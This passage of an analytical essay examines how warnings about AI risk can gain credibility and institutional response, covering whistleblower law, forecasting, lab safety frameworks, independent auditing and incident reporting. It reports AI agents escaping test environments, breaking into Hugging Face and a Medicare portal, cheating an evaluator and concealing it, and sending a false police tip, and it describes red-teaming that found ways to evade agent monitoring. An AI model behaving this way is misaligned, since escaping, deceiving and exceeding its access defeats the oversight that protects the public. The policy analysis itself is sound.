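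The best evidence on patient grants comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and gives its researchers a great deal of freedom, with equally accomplished scientists on government grants with shorter review cycles and fixed goals. The institute's scientists produced many more highly cited papers, but also 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had published before their appointment. The institute had picked already outstanding scientists, so a funder with unproven applicants might get more of the rarely cited papers and fewer of the highly cited ones.

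A donor who wants the work done is glad when others contribute, whereas a hedge fund client's share of the profits shrinks when others invest. That should make donors more willing than investors to commit early.

An endowment offers the most protection and costs the most. At a payout of 4% a year, a group that spends $5 million a year needs $125 million, five times the cost of a five-year grant. It can then ignore impatient sponsors indefinitely, but it can also ignore sound criticism. A cheaper arrangement is a grant that the sponsor can end at any time with two years' notice. This resembles the longer withdrawal terms in Hombert and Thesmar's data, and a sponsor that decides the grant was a mistake pays for only two more years. The money has to be in the group's own account, though, because a promised grant can go unpaid if the sponsor collapses, as FTX did.

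### Is a warning protected if nobody has broken the law?

Employees who give warnings risk their jobs as well as their funding. Whistleblower laws are the usual remedy, but most protect only reports of illegal conduct, which leaves many warnings about AI risk unprotected.

California narrowed the gap with SB 53, a September 2025 law on the most capable AI models. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can now report a breach of the law's safety rules, such as a misleading public statement about a catastrophic risk. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can also report a danger that breaks no law. But the danger must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also take one of a few forms, such as help with a biological weapon or a model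 that escapes its developer's control.

California's AI whistleblower law doesn't protect contractors, even though laboratories often use them to test models for dangerous behavior. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists their removal among the amendments to the bill, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late changes had narrowed eligibility. To be protected, an employee who reports a catastrophic risk has to tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to act. The law doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so it may be of little use in disputes like the one over the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026.

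The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security that their employer had failed to deal with, whether or not it broke a law. A worker who lost their job for reporting such a danger could get it back, along with damages and double the lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

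Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI whistleblower bill in May 2025. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the House had passed the defense bill, but only a committee had approved it in the Senate, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the whistleblower bill that month. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Those might include parts of SB 53, which would weaken the protection that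 already exists.

The European Union protects more people, but generally only when they report a breach of the law. Since 2 August 2026, its whistleblower rules have explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a neglected danger is more likely to be illegal in Europe than in the United States. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide that the whistleblower rules protect employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation. If a company dismisses someone who has made a report, it has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the rules cover risks from a model that a company uses only internally, and at least one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

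Whistleblowers can report directly to the EU's AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office should say what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says the channel also accepts reports of other activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust. But the law protects only people whose contracts come under EU law, and most staff at the American laboratories have American contracts.

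| Law | Status in autumn 2026 | Who is protected | Does a danger count if it breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees | Only above a high threshold, and only for staff who work on risk |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Employees and contractors, past and present | Yes, if it is substantial and specific |
| EU whistleblower rules | In force for the AI Act since August | Almost anyone with a work connection, under an EU contract | Generally no |

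New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's because it covers contractors and dangers to public health and safety. In September 2026, the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

All three laws in the table protect people who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. Without that protection, people could not safely speak before the evidence is complete. But it makes it harder for companies to fire someone who keeps raising weak alarms, and it gives officials more reports to sort. The laws may also deter retaliation less than they seem to. California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that the law counts as large, though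 an employee's own lawsuit could cost the company more.

### Paying people who report wrongdoing

Besides protecting whistleblowers from some losses, American financial law pays them. Since 2010 the SEC has given them 10–30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Koivula and Koch report that the program has led to more than $6.3 billion in penalties.

The SEC's whistleblower program has also attracted many useless tips. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received nearly 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It paid 47 people a total of about $255 million that year, mostly for tips sent much earlier. A false tip earns nothing, but sending one takes almost no effort. The SEC can now bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards.

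Paying whistleblowers seems to bring out more correct accusations without lowering their average quality, at least when accusations take real effort to make and a court eventually checks them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared corporate fraud in health care with fraud in other industries. Health companies earn much of their money from the government, and people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% elsewhere, and they found no sign that the rewards had led to more frivolous lawsuits. Dey and colleagues found that after court rulings made rewards easier to win, employees filed more lawsuits and a larger share of them ended in settlements.

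Rewards like the SEC's are difficult to apply to AI warnings because they are paid out of penalties, which require someone to have broken a law. Even then, the sums may be too small. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million for each violation but gives whistleblowers no share. At the SEC's rates of 10 to 30 percent, a share of the maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity to stay free to criticize OpenAI, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Paying a percentage of the penalty also gives employees a reason to wait until a violation has grown instead of warning early.

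A government could pay a fixed prize to anyone who reports a danger that independent testers then confirm. That would favor correct warnings over false alarms, but only for dangers that a test can confirm. The prize would not help an employee who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast.

### Building a record before the main event

Someone who predicts a catastrophe can also make smaller predictions that come due sooner. A common way to score them is the Brier score:

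score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a warner and a skeptic forecast the same ten events, which they disagree about. The warner gives each a 60% chance and the skeptic gives each 30%. If six happen, the warner's score is 0.24 and the skeptic's is 0.33. If only three happen, the warner's is 0.30 and the skeptic's is 0.21.

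A record like this can offset the confidence a warner loses when years pass without a disaster. In the earlier example, five such years cut an observer's confidence in the warner from 50% to 38%. If six of the ten smaller events have also happened, the observer's confidence is 81% instead. This assumes that the events are independent and that the warner's forecasts of them follow from the same theory as the warning. If all ten depend on a single technical breakthrough, they provide little more evidence than one event would.

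Making predictions that others can check separates correct warnings from false alarms better than the other measures available to warners. If only three of ten predicted events happen, an observer's confidence in the warner should fall from 50% to 14%, not counting any years that passed without the harm they warned of. But if 1,000 people guess the outcomes of ten 50-50 events, about one will get all ten right by luck, and that person will probably attract the attention. Forecasters can also choose easy questions or quietly drop their failures. It helps if somebody else picks the questions in advance and publishes every result.

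Even an informal forecasting record can lead people to take a forecaster's later warnings seriously. In August 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that anticipated models that reason step by step and American restrictions on AI chip exports. Many readers took "AI 2027" seriously partly because of that essay. But the essay gave few numerical probabilities, so readers were judging it from an overall impression and might have forgotten its misses.

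A good record of predicting AI progress doesn't prove someone right about danger. Predictions about how AI systems will behave, such as whether they will hide misconduct from their developers, are more relevant than predictions about test scores. People who give warnings are also penalized for being precise, as the AI Futures Project found when it changed its published dates.

### The cost of waiting in a prediction market

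A prediction market lets someone without a reputation or a sponsor profit from having better information than others. In its simplest form, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and others read the price as a probability. When an informed trader buys, the price rises, which publicizes the warning. Nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, but traders can bet on smaller disasters and on signs that might precede larger ones.

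The trouble is the wait. Suppose a contract will pay $1 in ten years if a certain kind of AI accident has happened by then. It trades at 10 cents, but an informed trader correctly puts the chance at 20%, so the contract is really worth 20 cents. The trader expects to double the money, which over ten years comes to

(0.20 / 0.10)^(1/10) − 1 = 7.2% a year

A broad stock fund might earn as much without an 80% chance of losing everything. If the contract paid out after one year, the same mispricing would earn 100%.

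The wait for a payout discourages traders from correcting prices that are too high even more than prices that are too low, because someone who thinks an event is unlikely has to put up most of the dollar to bet against it. The table shows when an informed trader who wants at least 7% a year would correct the price of a contract on an event with a true chance of 20%. In the last row, the exchange invests everyone's stakes at 4% a year and gives the winner the interest, so the contract pays $1.48.

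| Time until payment | Worth buying below | Worth betting against above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 19 cents | 25 cents |
| 3 years | 16 cents | 35 cents |
| 10 years | 10 cents | 59 cents |
| 10 years, with interest | 15 cents | 40 cents |

The ten-year price could therefore be anywhere between 10 and 59 cents without giving this trader a reason to act. Since most of that range is above 20 cents, a market on a distant and fairly unlikely danger may make a false alarm look credible for years. Real prices show a bias in this direction. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Lionel Page and Robert Clemen, 2013) found that prices were fairly accurate for near-term events. For distant events, prices were too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones.

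### Can forecasters get paid sooner?

The simplest fix is to pay interest on stakes, which helps correct prices that are too high as well as those that are too low. Two large prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, have paid about 4% a year on at least some long-running contracts. They didn't introduce interest as an experiment, so it is hard to tell how much it has improved the accuracy of their prices. Paying the full 7% that traders want would close the gap in the table completely. An exchange could get near 7% by investing the stakes in shares, but traders would then bear the risk of a stock market crash.

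A second fix is to trade on a question that will be answered soon, such as whether METR will report by 2028 that an AI system has copied itself and avoided shutdown. A trader would then wait two years instead of ten or more. However, the worried experts and skeptics found in 2023 that it is hard to find a short-term question whose answer reveals enough about the larger danger. A market in short-term questions can still reward people who understand AI well, but someone who forecasts AI progress correctly and greatly exaggerates the danger would earn just as much.

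Another approach is to pay forecasters according to later forecasts, without waiting for the event. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market where people give their probabilities one after another. The market has a small chance of closing after each forecast. When it closes, nearly everyone earns more the closer their forecast was to the last one. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts and so should know the most. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that forecasters can expect to earn the most by being honest if everyone else is honest.

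If a scheme rewards forecasters for matching each other's answers, they can do well by repeating the conventional figure whenever they all expect the others to repeat it. A lone forecaster with a correct warning could then lose as much as a crank. An adviser who worries about reputation faces much the same temptation to repeat the conventional figure.

Experiments with a related method are somewhat encouraging. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock paid some people for correctly predicting what a group of skilled forecasters would say. On questions with known answers, these people were about as accurate as people paid for being right. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the method for its questions about 2100, whose answers can't yet be checked.

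The danger of rewarding conformity should be smaller if a separate panel makes the later forecast, after new evidence has had time to appear. Suppose a panel now gives a major AI accident a 5% chance, and a warner predicts that the same panel will say 15% in three years. If the evidence persuades the panel, the warner gets paid without waiting for an accident. If the alarm is false, the panel should stay near 5% and the warner loses. This rewards a correct warning early only if evidence appears before the disaster and the panel responds to it.

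## What would make institutions respond to a correct warning?

Someone who warns of a risk can't make an institution act, even with patient sponsors and a good track record. The institution has to judge the evidence, often while its money or reputation depends on the conclusion. Several reforms could make that judgment easier to reach or harder to put off.

### Agreeing beforehand on the danger signs

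An advance commitment is a public promise to take a specific action if a specific sign of danger appears. People who disagree about a risk often agree on what would count as evidence of it, and agreeing is easier before anyone knows which side the evidence will favor.

Suppose a company puts the chance that its next AI model is dangerous at 1%. The danger would cost $100 million and a safeguard against it costs $10 million, so the company sees no reason to buy the safeguard now. But it agrees with its critics about a test that would raise an alarm 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 5% of the time if it were safe. After an alarm, the company should raise its estimate to

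(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 15%

At 15%, the safeguard is worth buying, so the company can promise today to buy it after an alarm. Because alarms are rare, the company expects the promise to cost about $0.6 million and to prevent $0.9 million of losses.

If the public would bear 60% of the loss, then once the alarm sounds, the safeguard saves the company only about $6 million, which is less than it costs. The company may have made the promise to attract staff or discourage regulation, and by then it has already had much of that benefit. If nobody can enforce the promise, the company's only reason to keep it is concern for its reputation.

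At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty AI companies promised to publish frameworks that set limits on severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep it within those limits. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty failed to honor the commitment.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Low scores aren't surprising for such a young industry, and a company that copied the best practice of each of its rivals would score 54%. The wording is a more serious problem, because most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for steps as important as pausing development, and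 none scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Promises this vague leave the argument over how to respond until the danger appears, which advance commitments are supposed to prevent.

### What happened when models neared the thresholds

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy tied each level of model ability to a set of safeguards. In May 2025 the company introduced the third set, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The company wasn't sure its models had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, but it introduced them anyway and says the cost was reasonable.

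It also revised the policy that month so that the security standard no longer had to cover theft by sophisticated insiders. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no outside body could object or demand a justification.

Anthropic made a much larger change to its policy in February 2026. It had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if necessary. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version dropped this language. Protection against model theft by hostile governments became a recommendation to the whole industry, while existing safeguards stayed in place.

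Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and rivals to act, but its uncertainty about the risk weakened its case. It also thought that one company might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards.

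The old promise was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund report that the 2023 version let Anthropic relax its limits only in an "extreme emergency". The second version let it do so whenever a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Some changes are easy to miss. *Silent Revision* (2026) reports that a promise to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) disappeared from Anthropic's policy. The company had announced that it was removing hard commitments in general, but didn't mention that one.

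Williams and Freund first disliked the February revision but came to see it more favorably, because they think a company should admit its constraints rather than leave in place a promise it won't honor. They also accept Anthropic's point that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force it to pause.

The new version was still ambiguous. It set one threshold at AI that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's progress was close to that threshold, but too uncertain for an outsider to tell whether the company had reached it.

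OpenAI faced a clearer test on 7 August 2026, when it announced that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework says that OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company was introducing stricter controls and pausing the work on Astra that didn't yet meet them.

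OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it held back its largest training run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads "halt". The company can argue that it specified new controls quickly and continued only the work that met them. A critic can reply that development never fully stopped, and that OpenAI wrote the standard, ran most of the tests and decided it had passed. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders can also reject the advice of its internal safety group, though a board committee oversees them.

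Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs. OpenAI hadn't been running this monitoring on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what that model could do. A safety threshold only helps if the company notices when a model is near it.

| Date | Company | Threshold | What the company did |
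|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Help with chemical or biological weapons | Added the promised safeguards, though unsure they were needed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | More advanced abilities | Dropped its implied promise to pause |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | "Critical" hacking ability | Paused some work, then resumed under new controls |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | None | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

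In the last row, an unusual case, Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. No preset threshold prompted it either. Overall, the laboratories have kept their promises to add manageable safeguards, but they have either loosened their promises to stop or decided for themselves what those promises meant.

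Giving companies' frameworks legal force would help only if someone else set their minimum content. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. It might work better to require a company to show that its work is safe before continuing, because ambiguous evidence would then stop the work instead of letting it go on by failing to trigger a threshold. OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out early guidelines.

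### Who runs the tests?

When only an AI company has run the tests, an official has to trust its account or ignore it. If an independent group runs them and publishes what it finds, people who distrust the company can still use the results. A published result also reaches everyone at once, so officials who have been waiting for each other to act can act together.

OpenAI's safety result for its model Astra is an example of what outsiders have to take on trust unless they can check it themselves. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests itself, and a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested.

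Outsiders have begun to check such claims. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring. It also reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the work began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models. It had announced part of that change in August because of the break-in, so METR's findings probably weren't the only cause.

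On 16 November, OpenAI announced that four groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, were beginning assessments inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangements for disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. In September, Anthropic had promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's (*Who Can Say No?*, 2026).

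The weakness is that the company invites its own examiners. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. An AI company that chooses its own examiners creates the same conflict of interest, although measuring whether an AI system will deceive people is far harder than measuring pollution.

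The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. The Gujarat result is a reason for caution about this plan.

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a public authority the right to test. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation.

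Nobody knows yet how well this will work. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can't use its new powers on unreleased models, even though such models caused some of the worst incidents of 2026.

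### Reporting near misses

A near miss can restore confidence in a correct warning after several quiet years, but only if people hear about it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

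The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting system the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the reports in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics write to NASA about mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes their names and passes on the lessons. The FAA waives penalties for people who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, but not if they committed a crime or had an accident. NASA has received more than two million reports. Flying became safer for many reasons, so nobody can say how many crashes the system prevented.

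AI has no comparable system, and a case from 2026 suggests why that matters. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but said the incident was "completely unacceptable".

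In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable.

Confidential reporting would help with only part of this. A pilot who nearly hits a hill knows it at once, but an AI agent can do something wrong in one of thousands of automated runs without anyone noticing, so a company needs good monitoring before it has anything to report. Someone who makes a mistake in aviation can also report it without their employer's approval, whereas in both AI cases the company controlled what outsiders learned and had a reputation to protect. Laws that protect whistleblowers matter because they give employees another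 way to get the information out.

Deadlines could shorten the time between discovery and disclosure. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers who sign it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Such rules cover only what they define as an incident, and California's definition is narrow enough that the false tip almost certainly fell outside it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says California still has to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

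Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may lock in bad rules but waiting may leave people exposed. Collecting reports is a fairly cheap way to make waiting less dangerous. But reports can go unread, and a voluntary system can't show how common a problem is, because a rise in reports may only mean that more people are reporting.

### Scientific panels

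Officials who can't tell which expert to believe may trust a panel that has examined the evidence together. Two international panels now examine the evidence on AI. About a hundred experts contribute to the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates between them. The United Nations created the forty-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025.

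Much of their output describes what companies are doing. The second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), found that at least 12 companies had safety frameworks, that many of the measures in those frameworks were voluntary, and that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

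On 21 September 2026, the UN panel published its first thematic brief, which was about the events at OpenAI. As *Who Can Say No?* summarizes them, agents in OpenAI's tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The brief came out about two months after the last of these events, much sooner than a yearly report could have.

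A panel that reports only what its members agree on may leave out a correct minority's warning. In 2007 the UN's climate panel projected that seas would rise by 18–59 centimeters by the 2090s. It left out the possibility that ice sheets would flow faster into the sea, because scientists couldn't yet model this well enough. The panel explained the omission, but a reader who saw only the range could easily take 59 centimeters as the worst case. In its next report, in 2013, the panel projected a rise of 26–82 centimeters by the end of the century.

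The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 preserved the minority's view on loss of control over AI by describing the disagreement among experts. Some thought loss of control implausible, others likely, and others unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. However, an official can't learn from this description how many experts hold each view or why.

A minority view can also be lost when a panel summarizes its estimates in a single number. If 90 experts put a risk at 0.5% and 10 put it at 30%, the median is 0.5% and the average is about 3.5%. A precaution worth taking only if the risk is at least 2% would look justified by the average but not by the median. Neither figure is the right summary if the ten have studied something the others haven't, or if they are wrong. It is better for the panel to show the whole spread of estimates and let dissenters explain theirs.

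Nobody has to do anything about what either panel publishes. American transport safety has a partial remedy. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't make rules. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the law requires the secretary to reply in writing within 90 days and to give reasons for any refusal. A similar duty for AI would make it harder for an institution to ignore a warning without rejecting it, and critics could test the stated reasons against later events. The duty fails if the reply is a formality. It should probably cover only a few recognized bodies, because an agency that had to answer everyone would soon give poor answers.

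### Do officials act on evidence?

Evidence from outside AI suggests that institutions do respond to good evidence, at least when acting on it is easy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued studies with larger samples more highly, and changed their beliefs when they heard the results. In the other, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

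Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos found a less encouraging pattern in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), which followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomized trials of small changes to letters and other messages to residents. Although the cities had unusually relevant evidence from their own trials, they adopted only 27% of the changes. The strength of a trial's results did little to predict whether the city adopted the change. Cities adopted 67% of the changes to messages they already sent, but only 12% of the changes that needed a new message. Inertia probably explains the difference, because a city that already sends a letter only has to alter its text.

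Slowing AI development costs far more than sending tax letters and draws far more objections, so the results may overstate how readily governments would act on research about AI. They still suggest that institutions are more likely to act on a warning if the response fits into something they already do, as when governments sped up a planned change of encryption. Similarly, a new safety test is more likely to be adopted if a regulator already has to approve the product. This also means that better evidence won't be enough if nobody has the job of acting on it.

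### What one country or company can do alone

A government can require its own agencies to answer scientific advice without the cooperation of other countries. Incident reporting also works in a single country, as it did for American aviation. A company that voluntarily publishes its accidents may look worse than rivals that don't, so reporting is easier to sustain if the law requires it of all of them. Other places may then copy the law. Singer and colleagues say SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

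The European Union can also require testing even if other governments don't, because its market is so large that most AI companies want to sell there. It has less power over a company that delays its European release, and the least over a model that nobody plans to sell.

A company acting alone can add inexpensive safeguards and delay its work briefly. Anthropic is trying out a rule that keeps each new frontier model out of research on making AI more capable for the first 14 days after training. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a laboratory finished a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would take up about 12% of the time between models, and a 90-day wait would take up 75%. A company could probably manage the 14-day wait alone, but could manage the 90-day wait only if its rivals waited too.

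The competition that the laboratories blame for their own inaction makes longer pauses harder. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up almost half its lead.

Amodei still thinks one company's example can change the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. His view has some support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's first safety framework within months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that to lead by example Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence, which pushes its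 rivals to race too. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if the safety standard they copy is still far too low.

When one company weakens its promises, others can also follow. Williams and Freund worry that other laboratories will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to do so. A company could instead promise to pause if its main rivals do, and it would give up little until they agreed. But each company would need to know that the others had paused, so evaluators would have to work inside all of them, including those in China.
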